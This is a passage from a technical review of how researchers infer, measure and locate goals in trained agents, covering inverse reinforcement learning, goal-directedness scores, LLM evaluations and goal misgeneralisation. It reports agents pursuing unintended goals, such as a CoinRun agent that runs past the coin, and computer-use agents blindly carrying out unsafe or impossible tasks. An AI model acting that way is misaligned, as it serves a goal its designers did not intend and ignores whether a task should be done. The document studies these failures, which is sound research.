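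Acting on an inferred reward could have severe consequences. Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret. Yet people regularly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call *normative assumptions*. An observer has to add these assumptions to the data, because they cannot be inferred from any amount of behaviour.

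### Behavioural models that are slightly wrong

Most applications of inverse reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming a particular planner, such as Boltzmann rationality. The assumption will never be exactly right for a person, so it matters how much a small mistake in it can change the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure this error with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

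A wrong value of β rescales the inferred differences in value but doesn't change the ranking. If the observer of the robot in the hall assumes β = 1 instead of 0.5, the inferred difference falls from 4.4 to 2.2, and all other differences halve too.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead an observer to infer a reward that trains the wrong behaviour. Suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.89, and the observer infers the robot's true reward plus an extra 1,780 for entering the kitchen and −2,000 for leaving it at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.89, the later penalty is worth 1,780 when the robot enters, so the two extra terms cancel and the observer has no evidence against them. (For longer stays, a matching penalty at each step keeps the balance.) With the real discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth 1,800, so even the shortest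 visit reduces the return by 20. This outweighs the reward of 10 for cleaning the kitchen, so a robot trained on the inferred reward would stay out.

A smaller mistake by the observer requires a larger extra term, but the robot's behaviour doesn't limit the term's size. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake about the discount factor. The same is true of mistakes about transition probabilities. Suppose crossing the rug works 90% of the time and the observer assumes 89%. A bonus of 110 for getting across and a penalty of 890 for slipping cancel out on average in the observer's model, but in reality they add an average of 10 to the value of each attempt.

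Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. With β = 1, a robot that values driving 0.02 more than cleaning drives 50.5% of the time, and one that values it 0.02 less drives 49.5% of the time. The two robots have opposite preferences, but a thousand observations might not be enough to tell them apart.

These are worst-case results. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would be unlikely to add a bonus of 1,780 and a penalty of 2,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, but the true reward must be among those that remain. So inverse reinforcement learning may often work well in practice, but its output is weak evidence about an agent's goal unless someone checks it in other ways.

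### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal that best fits a policy. How well that goal fits is a separate question. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

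Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success that a mouse could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. In this example, these are the Boltzmann-rational policies, one for each value of β.
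3. Pick the policy that best predicts the mouse. This is the one with β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
4. Compare its predictions with those of a coin toss. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss it is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, which is the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

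The score measures how much evidence the behaviour provides that the mouse is not moving at random. After ten trials, the 0.8 mouse's behaviour is typically about 7 times as likely under the goal-directed model as under coin tosses. For the perfect mouse, the factor is 1,024. Tasks with more decisions allow higher scores because each decision can add evidence.

A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, because the set of models includes policies with negative β, which prefer low utility, and one of these predicts the cheese-avoiding mouse equally well. This makes sense if the score measures how unlikely the mouse's success or failure is to be an accident, since missing the cheese every time takes as much information about its location as finding it every time. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for mice that do worse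 than chance. That would separate the two mice, but it wouldn't show whether the second one dislikes cheese or is bad at getting it, the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Choosing what the goal is about

Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It finds the cheese half the time, and no policy based on wanting or avoiding cheese predicts its behaviour better than a coin toss, so it scores 0. But if the utility function can depend on the mouse's action, a utility of +1 for going left predicts its behaviour perfectly and gives it the maximum score of 0.69. With action-based utilities, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that every deterministic policy maximises some reward. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness with respect to outcomes. They also note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness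 towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative, since the text consists of its actions.

Restricting goals to outcomes still leaves some arbitrariness. If the mouse's final position counts as an outcome, the mouse that always goes left is perfectly directed towards being on the left. A policy may also score low because it pursues something that nobody thought to measure, so a low score shows only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal.

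For goal-conditioned policies, the outcome has to include the instruction. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner always goes to whichever room its owner asks for, the hall or the kitchen, and the owner asks for each equally often. It scores 0 with respect to its final room, because no fixed preference between the rooms predicts where it goes. It scores 0.69 with respect to whether the room matches the instruction, because the instruction now has the same role as the location of the cheese.

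If the robot can affect next week's state of the flat only through tomorrow's, its goal-directedness score for tomorrow's state must be at least as high as its score for next week's. An evaluator can therefore look for evidence of a distant goal in the robot's effect on tomorrow's state, without waiting for the long-term result.

If the utility function is unknown, an algorithm can search for the one that gives the highest goal-directedness score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. An optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 with respect to the true reward. When the goal was three squares long, an optimal policy scored only 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task. But the best utility function the search found gave this second policy a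 score of 33.6, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and fewer policies do well when only those squares are rewarded.

The score falls quickly when a policy makes random mistakes. A policy that chose its move at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 with respect to the true reward and 26.1 with respect to the best utility function found. This is probably because the measure's models of imperfect agents rarely make costly mistakes, whereas a random move is as likely to lead over the cliff as into a harmless detour. So a low score for a particular goal can result from mistakes that the models rarely make, as well as from a lack of goal-directedness.

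Calculating the score requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be too slow in large environments. The score covers only the situations that the policy encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different places. The score also depends only on behaviour, so a lookup table and a planner that make the same moves get the same score.

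### Simple goals and random rewards

Besides restricting goals to outcomes, one can exclude trivial explanations by penalising complicated goals. MacDermott and colleagues describe one such method, by Orseau and colleagues (2018), which calculates the probability that a system is a goal-directed "agent" rather than a "device". It assumes that agents usually take the best action but sometimes act at random. It also gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability, so the trivial reward for an arbitrary policy has a very low prior. Xu and Rivera point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

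AI safety researchers have made the related proposal that goal-directed policies have short descriptions. A description such as "it is going to cell 4" can stay short as the environment grows. Very few policies can be described so briefly. In a corridor of 1,000 cells there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of up to 100 bits, so at most one policy in 2⁸⁹⁹ has a description that short.

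However, "always go left" is also a short description, and most people wouldn't call that policy goal-directed. It does nothing to make sure it can keep going left if something gets in the way. So a short description is at best a sign of goal-directedness, not a definition. Its length also depends on whether one describes the network itself or the program that trains it. A program that trains a chess player might be a few thousand lines long while the network it produces has a billion parameters. The program counts as a short description of the network, even if it takes a year to run, but the network doesn't have to contain anything as simple as the program. And as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite, so a short description may support the claim that a policy has some goal without identifying which.

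Xu and Rivera compare ways of generating policies. One is to pick a policy at random. Another is to pick a reward function at random and use a policy that is optimal or nearly so for it. Their score is the ratio of two probabilities:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

The corridor shows how this works. Suppose the robot considers only the reward in the next cell, and the four rewards are random, so that all 24 ways of ordering them are equally likely. RRRR is optimal if cell 1 has the lowest reward and cell 4 the highest, which is true of 2 orderings. LLRR is optimal if both ends have higher rewards than both middle cells, which is true of 4. No ordering makes LRLR optimal. A randomly picked policy is equally likely to be any of the 16, so

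- G(RRRR) = (2/24) / (1/16) ≈ 1.3
- G(LLRR) = (4/24) / (1/16) ≈ 2.7
- G(LRLR) = 0

The score excludes LRLR without anyone having to guess the robot's goal. But it rates LLRR twice as highly as RRRR only because more rewards lead to it, and "go to the nearest end" doesn't seem twice as goal-directed as "go to cell 4". Xu and Rivera also use *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero in most places, so an agent has to plan further ahead. If only one cell of the corridor has a reward and the robot plans ahead, the only possible policies are the five that each go to a single cell.

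In larger environments there are too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to recognise which process produced a policy. They generated 10,000 small environments with 10 states and 4 actions, used optimal policies in half and random policies in the rest, and gave the classifier features of each policy. The most useful feature was whether the policy stays in the same state, followed by how many states it can reach. Policies that stayed put less and reached more states scored higher. This fits the results on optimal policies and power, although Xu and Rivera chose these features partly because of those results.

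They also fine-tuned Llama 2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, on maths problems. Some versions learned from one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text and others from every token, as rough equivalents of sparse and dense rewards. A classifier using the models' internal activations could tell the versions apart, even for models trained on a different set of problems. It also placed models that had learned from ten tokens between the two. The kind of training therefore leaves a recognisable trace in the model. This is weak evidence about goals, because a model that learns from one token per text isn't obviously more goal-directed than one that learns from all of them.

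### Do language models use the abilities they have?

All these measures partly confuse purpose with skill. A clumsy mouse that tries hard to find the cheese may score lower than a skilled one that makes little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

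GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Towers made from random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow an average of 18 cm, and the towers it actually builds average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) ≈ 0.67. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

Their four tasks all involve three, four or five blocks:

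| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | measure blocks and build the tallest tower of two | estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | the same, plus building a given arrangement |
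| Combined | do the same without knowing the heights | all of the above |

To find out what is achievable, Everitt and colleagues test the abilities separately and simulate a model that uses them fully. For Information Gathering, they ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. The simulation adds errors of this size to the true heights and picks the two blocks that then seem tallest. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the average height.

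They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task. (The shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.)

The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Each measurement is typically off by 10% of the block's height, so one measurement of an 8 cm block is off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of four by about 0.4 cm. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but then built a suboptimal tower without doing so.

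Goal-directedness also differed from success. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness scores because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they could build a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute. The ranking of models was similar across all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something general about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

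The models could have done worse because the larger tasks involve longer texts. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length doesn't explain most of the gap. A harder problem is that training may have taught the models to be brief. A model that stops measuring early might be consistently pursuing brevity, but the score covers only the goal given in the prompt.

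These models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's responses. Later work on agents that operate a computer found what looks like the opposite problem. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents for "blind goal-directedness", the tendency to pursue a task even when it is unsafe, unreasonable or impossible. On average, the agents showed this tendency in 80.8% of cases. Some small models rarely completed the harmful tasks, but this was because they lacked the ability. The two results are compatible, since an agent may carry out a task carelessly and also fail to consider whether it should do the task at all.

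Everitt and colleagues' method relies on the goal input both to give the model the main task and to give it each subtask separately. A robot trained on a single fixed reward can't be told to estimate the height of a block, so the evaluator would have to find another way to assess its capabilities.

### Measures as a check before using a goal-based method

A measure of goal-directedness could help decide whether a goal-based method is suitable for a policy. This works best for inverse reinforcement learning. After inferring a reward based on outcomes, one can calculate how much better than chance it predicts the policy. If it predicts the policy hardly better than chance, there is no reason to treat it as the policy's goal.

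A high score is harder to interpret, because several goals may predict the same behaviour. In training, for example, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level predicted the same behaviour for the CoinRun agent. The check is therefore much more useful if one infers the goal in some situations and tests its predictions in others where the likely alternatives lead to different behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment in this way to separate true goals from ones that only correlate with them.

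For other methods, the score measures the wrong property. Recovering a world model requires a policy that does well at many either-or goals, so the right check is to measure the policy's regret on such goals. The perfect mouse has the highest possible score but may be unable to pursue anything except cheese. The power-seeking theorem for retargetable decision-makers depends on how the training process responds to different rewards, which we can't determine from a single finished policy. A method that looks for a goal inside a network needs evidence about the network's computation, which a behavioural score doesn't provide. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore tests the model's behaviour and also examines its internal representations.

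## Experiments extending goal-reaching algorithms to arbitrary rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning can help an agent that is learning many tasks decide which of them an old run is useful training data for. Researchers have used it this way to extend a well-known technique for goal-reaching agents to any family of rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning often can't identify the reward an agent is pursuing, but that matters less for this use. A separate line of research trains an agent before anyone has chosen a reward.

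### Relabelling failed runs

*Hindsight experience replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) lets a goal-reaching agent learn from failed runs by changing the goal afterwards. If a robot sets out for the study but ends up in the kitchen, the algorithm stores each step twice, once with the study as the goal and once with the kitchen as the goal and the reward recalculated to match.

This works because the goal doesn't change the environment. The wheels slip on the rug just as often whichever button the owner pressed. But the learning algorithm has to be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy wouldn't take.

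Suppose instead that the owner sets weights for cleanliness, noise and battery wear. A run that left half the flat dirty but made hardly any noise would have been decent under some other weights. But labelling each run with the weights that maximise its return would give nearly every run the same label, because some weights produce higher returns than others for almost any run.

Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, avoid this by comparing the run's return on each task with what was achievable on that task. They give a run τ the label ψ with probability

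q(ψ|τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ))

Here p(ψ) is how common task ψ is, and R_ψ(τ) is the total reward of run τ on that task. Z(ψ) is the sum of e^R over all possible runs, with each run weighted by the probability of the environment's random events in it. Its logarithm equals the highest expected return a policy can get on the task, counting a bonus for acting unpredictably.

Suppose only two runs are possible, and that the tasks "clean" and "quiet" are equally common.

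| Run | Return on "clean" | Return on "quiet" |
|---|---|---|
| thorough | 12 | 0 |
| gentle | 9 | 3 |

Without log Z, the gentle run would get the label "clean" more than 99% of the time, because 9 is well above 3. But log Z is about 12.05 for "clean" and 3.05 for "quiet". Subtracting it leaves the gentle run with −3.05 for "clean" and −0.05 for "quiet", so it gets the label "quiet" 95% of the time. The thorough run gets the label "clean" equally often.

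Ordinary hindsight relabelling is the special case where the reward is 0 if the run ends at the goal and −∞ if it doesn't. Since e^(−∞) is 0, every goal except the place where the run ended has probability 0. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this reward is convenient but rarely what people care about.

The ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning matter little here. The designer lists the possible tasks in advance, so the trivial rewards that fit any policy aren't among them. It is also enough to know which task a run is useful for, without knowing what the robot was trying to do.

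Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that relabelling never moves the data further from the runs and labels that an ideal multi-task agent would produce. This is because the formula gives the best way to label the runs, and keeping the original labels is one of the options. The proof applies to the exact formula, but the off-policy algorithm labels single steps rather than whole runs, uses estimated Q-values in place of returns, and estimates Z from a batch of stored steps.

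Labelling single steps also lets an agent learn to combine parts of different paths. In one small grid, the data contained a path from A to B and another from C to D that crossed it. Relabelling with the final state can only teach the agent that A leads to B. Inverse reinforcement learning also labelled steps from A with the goal D, because an agent can switch paths at the crossing. Only an agent trained on these labels learned to reach all the goals.

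### What the 2020 experiments found

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested the method on six simulated goal-reaching tasks, including a four-legged walker, a robotic finger that turns a knob, and two robot arms. They compared it with no relabelling and with relabelling by the final state, a later state in the same run, or a random task. Their method always learned at least as fast as the others. Relabelling by the final state did well on some tasks but worse than relabelling by a random task on others. When they made the rewards on two tasks much sparser, only their method learned anything.

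They then moved on to more general tasks. One was a two-legged walker whose reward was a weighted sum of torso height, speed, foot position and effort. Another was a robot arm that had to get within a given distance of a goal, and the third had a fixed list of 32 targets. The usual relabelling methods didn't apply, so the only comparisons were random labels and none. Inverse reinforcement learning learned faster on all three tasks and reached a clearly higher final reward on two. (Most of these results are learning curves, so there is no single figure for the improvement.)

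In another set of experiments, they removed the task labels from collections of demonstrations, inferred new labels, and trained a policy to copy the demonstrations. Copying without labels did no better than acting at random, while copying with the inferred labels did far better. They also tested adding a constant bonus to one task's reward. Without log Z, too many demonstrations got that task's label and the resulting policy performed poorly. The bonus made no difference when log Z was included.

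*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) handles differences in reward scale between tasks by ranking runs. For each new run, the algorithm samples some random tasks and calculates the share of recent runs that the new one beats on each. A run that beats 97% of recent runs at being quiet but only 40% at cleaning gets the label "quiet", even if cleaning gives larger rewards. A version that needs less computation subtracts the agent's expected return on the task from the run's actual return.

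The experiments covered five simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each method. The ranking method had the best final performance and needed as little as 20% as much experience as the alternatives. One task was a two-legged runner with adjustable reward weights for speed, rotation, height and energy use. Hindsight experience replay can't relabel these weights because they aren't states that the runner could have reached.

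In two of the tasks, a moving point or a robot arm had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and saving energy. Hindsight experience replay performed worse on both because it could relabel only the target. If the robot takes a curved path and ends up in the wrong place, moving the target to the end of the path makes the run a success, but an inefficient one, because a straight line would have been shorter. Li and colleagues' method also moves the obstacle inside the curve, which makes the detour sensible.

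The ranking compares each run with up to 500 earlier ones, and it was much slower than the other methods on the two most complex robots. The version that needs less computation usually did about as well. But in a test with known tasks, this version often chose the wrong label when saving energy was very important, probably because the agent's estimates of its own returns were inaccurate in those cases.

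Hindsight relabelling requires a policy that takes the task as an input and a family of rewards that the designer can write down and calculate for stored steps, but the goals don't have to be states. It doesn't help a robot with one fixed reward, which has no other task to practise. Any policy can still supply the runs, because the reward formula doesn't depend on why the policy acted as it did.

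### Training before there is a reward

Much of the more recent research on agents that can handle many rewards is about *zero-shot reinforcement learning*. The agent trains without knowing its task, then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy with no further training or planning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) treats goal-conditioned agents as a special case in which every task is to reach a particular state.

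Many of these methods use the fact that a policy's return is the sum of its discounted visits to states, weighted by the states' rewards. In the four-cell corridor, suppose γ = 0.5 and the robot starts in cell 2. Under LLLL, it spends one step in cell 2 and the rest in cell 1. Its discounted number of visits is 1 for cell 2 and 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 for cell 1. Under RRRR, the numbers are 1 for cell 2, 0.5 for cell 3 and 0.5 for cell 4. These numbers are called the *successor representation*. If both ends of the corridor now have a reward of 1, we can use them to calculate that LLLL is worth 1 and RRRR is worth 0.5, without running either policy again.

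Most environments have too many states to track visits to each one. *Successor features* instead track totals of a few chosen quantities. Suppose a policy will collect 5 units of dirt and make 3 units of noise, after discounting. The policy is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 to an owner who values each unit of dirt at 1 and each unit of noise at −0.5, and 5 − 6 = −1 to an owner who values noise at −2 instead. If the reward also depends on wet paint, which isn't one of the features, the calculation can only use the closest approximation to the reward that dirt and noise allow.

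This evaluates a policy but doesn't find a new one. One way to do that is *generalised policy improvement*, which keeps a library of policies. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any policy in the library. Suppose the library contains the policies for reaching each end of the corridor, and the reward is again 1 at both ends. The values of the cells are:

| Cell | LLLL | RRRR | LLRR |
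|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |

In cell 2, going left and then following LLLL is worth 1, while going right and then following RRRR is worth 0.5, so the robot goes left. In cell 3 it goes right for the same reason, and at each end it stays put. The resulting policy is LLRR, which is the best policy for this reward but is not in the library.

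Mixing the two policies doesn't work as well as LLRR, which gets a return of 1. If the robot in cell 2 tosses a coin once and then sticks with LLLL or RRRR, its expected return is 0.75. If it tosses a coin at every step, its expected return is only 0.5, because it wanders between the ends.

A library of goal-reaching policies can still miss the best policy when there are penalties along the way. Suppose a robot starts in the hall of a flat with seven places arranged in a ring, and the kitchen is two moves away in one direction and five in the other. The short way crosses wet paint, which gives a reward of −5. Each step in the kitchen gives a reward of 1, the robot can stay there, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The short way has a return of −4.5 + 8.1 = 3.6, and the long way has a return of 5.9.

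The library's policy for the kitchen always takes the shortest route. Even if the robot took one step the long way, this policy would send it back, because the kitchen would then be three moves away over the paint and four the other way. No other policy in the library collects more reward starting from the hall, so the robot crosses the paint. Adding a policy trained to avoid paint would fix this. Di Ventura and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of loss. The bound grows with the difference between the new reward and the closest reward for which the library has an optimal policy.

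### Forward-backward representations

*Forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier developed in 2021, don't need to search a library. They give every reward an embedding z, which is a short list of numbers, and train one network to act well for every z. The network B turns each state into an embedding. The network F is trained so that

F(s,a,z) · B(s′) ≈ discounted visits to s′ / share of s′ in the training data

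where the visits are those of a robot that takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. The embedding of a reward r is its reward-weighted average of state embeddings:

z = average of r(s)B(s) over the training data

For a single goal, the reward is zero in all other states, so only one term in the sum for z is left. If the designer scales the goal's reward to make up for how rare the state is in the data, z is B(goal). A goal is therefore one point in the embedding space, and a general reward is a weighted sum of such points.

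In the corridor, we can give each cell its own coordinate. The embedding for reaching cell 1 is then (1, 0, 0, 0), and the embedding for reaching cell 4 is (0, 0, 0, 1). The embedding for rewards at both ends is their sum, (1, 0, 0, 1). The policies don't add in the same way. The policy for z picks the action with the highest F(s,a,z) · z, which gives LLLL for cell 1, RRRR for cell 4 and LLRR for their sum. In cell 2, LLLL moves the robot left and RRRR moves it right, and the best choice when both ends have rewards depends on how far away each reward is.

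If F and B satisfy the equation exactly for every z, the policy for z is optimal for any reward whose embedding is z. Satisfying it exactly is easy with four cells and four coordinates. A large environment has far more states than coordinates, so different rewards share an embedding and the equation holds only approximately.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler version. It learns F and B only for the policy that produced the training data, then improves on that policy once for each reward. In the corridor, data from a robot that moves at random would be enough. With rewards at both ends, random movement gives the end cells a value of 1.5 and the middle cells 0.5, so choosing the better neighbour gives LLRR. Di Ventura and colleagues note that a single improvement is generally not guaranteed to be optimal, although they say the method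 has performed well in practice.

### Where training on goals falls short

An embedding can work well for goals and be useless for other rewards. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot uses each cell's number as its one-coordinate embedding. Every goal has a different embedding, so an agent trained only on goals can learn the right policy for each. But if cells 1 and 2 have the same reward, their embeddings add up to 3, so the agent goes to cell 3, where there is no reward. If the rewards are at the two ends, the embedding is 5, which the agent never saw in training.

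*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) explains that when several rewards share an embedding, the best policy is the one that is optimal for their average, weighted by how likely each reward is. This average therefore depends on the kinds of task the designer expects.

One option is to assume *white noise* rewards, where the reward in each state is an independent random number. Ollivier proves that, under this assumption, the average reward for an embedding is the weighted sum of features used in successor features. For the corridor robot with one coordinate, an embedding of 3 would mean rewards increase steadily from cell 1 to cell 4, so the best policy is RRRR. Every positive embedding gives the same policy, so the robot would go to cell 4 whichever cell was the goal.

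If the designer expects only single goals, the average reward function for an embedding of 3 has a reward in cell 3 and nothing elsewhere. The usual formula for successor features then no longer gives the right policy, even though the embedding identifies the goal perfectly. For this case, Ollivier advises giving the agent the goal itself and training it with something like hindsight experience replay, instead of using zero-shot methods.

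Training on white noise has its own weakness. Suppose there is one feature, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and γ is close to 1. The feature that maximises average performance is then zero in all but two states, and the agent goes to whichever of the two has the higher reward. This is the best it can do on average with so little information about the reward, but a goal in any other state has an embedding of zero, so the agent can't tell where to go. Assuming smoother rewards only changes which two states the agent compares.

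Ollivier therefore suggests training on a mixture of rewards. The mixture could include rewards placed on a few random states, with random positive or negative weights. With one state, this is ordinary goal-reaching, and as the number of states grows, it approaches white noise. He derives algorithms for these cases but doesn't test them, and he says it is unclear how much mixing would help.

Other researchers have already trained agents on mixtures of reward types. Di Ventura and colleagues describe Functional Reward Encoding, a 2024 method that trains on single goals, weighted sums of features and the outputs of random neural networks. Its encoder compresses a sample of states and their rewards into an embedding. Another 2024 method, Hilbert Representations, starts from goal-reaching. It learns a map of the environment in which distance corresponds to travel time, then trains policies to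 move in every direction on that map. For a new reward, it selects the direction whose rewards match most closely.

Di Ventura and colleagues also compared the sources of error in successor features with a library, forward-backward representations, and *universal successor features*, which replace the library with one network that covers all weights. They used a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, where they could calculate every error exactly. None of the methods had clearly lower total error. Successor features lost accuracy when the features couldn't express the reward. Forward-backward representations avoided this error but lost accuracy because F and B couldn't represent the visits exactly. More coordinates reduced that error but made the networks harder to fit.

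Their analysis also shows what goes wrong when the test rewards differ from the training rewards. If one network covers all tasks, its estimates get worse for unfamiliar rewards. If the agent uses a library of policies, the estimates for each policy stay as accurate as before, but the library may not contain the right policy. An agent trained only on goals can fail in either way, depending on how it is built.

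None of these studies trains an agent on goals alone and then tests it on a standard benchmark of general rewards, so it is hard to say how much performance is usually lost. Li and colleagues' results on avoiding obstacles are suggestive, but their agents trained on the full range of tasks, and only the relabelling was limited to goals.

### Beyond sums of rewards

Forward-backward representations are designed for ordinary rewards, so they can miss the randomised policies needed for objectives such as even exploration. Bagatella and colleagues therefore developed a *soft* version that trains each policy with a bonus for unpredictability. A policy whose embedding has length zero chooses actions uniformly at random, and policies become more deterministic as the length approaches 1.

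They prove that, with perfect training and enough capacity, these policies include a nearly optimal one for any smooth function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. No simple formula gives the right embedding, so the algorithm tries 1,024 embeddings, predicts how each one's policy would behave, and picks the one with the best predicted score.

In the simplest test, the agent picks a point on a plane and stays there. Both versions in this table used a separate generative model to predict where each policy would take the agent, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

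| Objective | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| reaching a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| imitating a deterministic agent | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| imitating a random agent | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| exploring evenly | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| reward with a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| robust reward | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The ordinary version is as good as the soft one at goals and ordinary rewards, but much worse at exploring and at satisfying a constraint. The 0.65 figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error of 0.52. Accurate predictions were also important. Without the generative model, the soft version scored only 0.49 on exploration and 0.00 on the constrained task.

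Bagatella and colleagues found similar differences on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. For the two-legged walker, they measured how evenly each policy was spread over states and actions. The soft version scored 18.0 and the ordinary version 9.9. When imitating a noisy expert's states and actions, the soft version had an error of 1.5, compared with 9.4. When only the expert's states counted, the errors were 5.3 and 5.4, so nearly all the benefit for the walker came from matching the randomness of the expert's actions. On ordinary rewards, the soft version generally did worse the more it randomised. With little randomness, it matched the ordinary version and did slightly better on the four-legged robot.

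## Studies of goals inside trained networks

An agent that can handle many rewards takes the current one as an input, so anyone can look up its task. Most policies are trained on a single reward and have no such input. If one of them pursues a goal, that goal has to be somewhere in the network, and it may differ from the one its designers intended. Researchers have looked for goals and plans inside several game-playing networks and a language model. Their methods differ in how much the researchers had to guess beforehand, and in what results they would give for a policy made of habits, which responds to each situation in a fixed way without representing any outcome.

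### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated CoinRun levels full of enemies and obstacles. The coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end, and reaching it gave the only reward, which was 10. When the researchers put the coin in a random place, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran to the end of the level without getting the coin.

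In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains competent in a new environment but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were optimising something else. In an ordinary failure to generalise, the agent would get stuck or die. Here, the reward function correctly rewarded the agent for getting the coin. But the training levels didn't distinguish that goal from the one the agent learned, so the outcome could depend only on the network's own tendency to learn some things more easily than others.

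When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin much less often in the tests, and raising that percentage helped further. Even the agent trained without randomly placed coins collected more of them than an agent that couldn't see coins would have by chance, so it hadn't learned to ignore coins completely.

The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the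 pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had.

An agent that runs to the end of the level might be heading for the wall or simply running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

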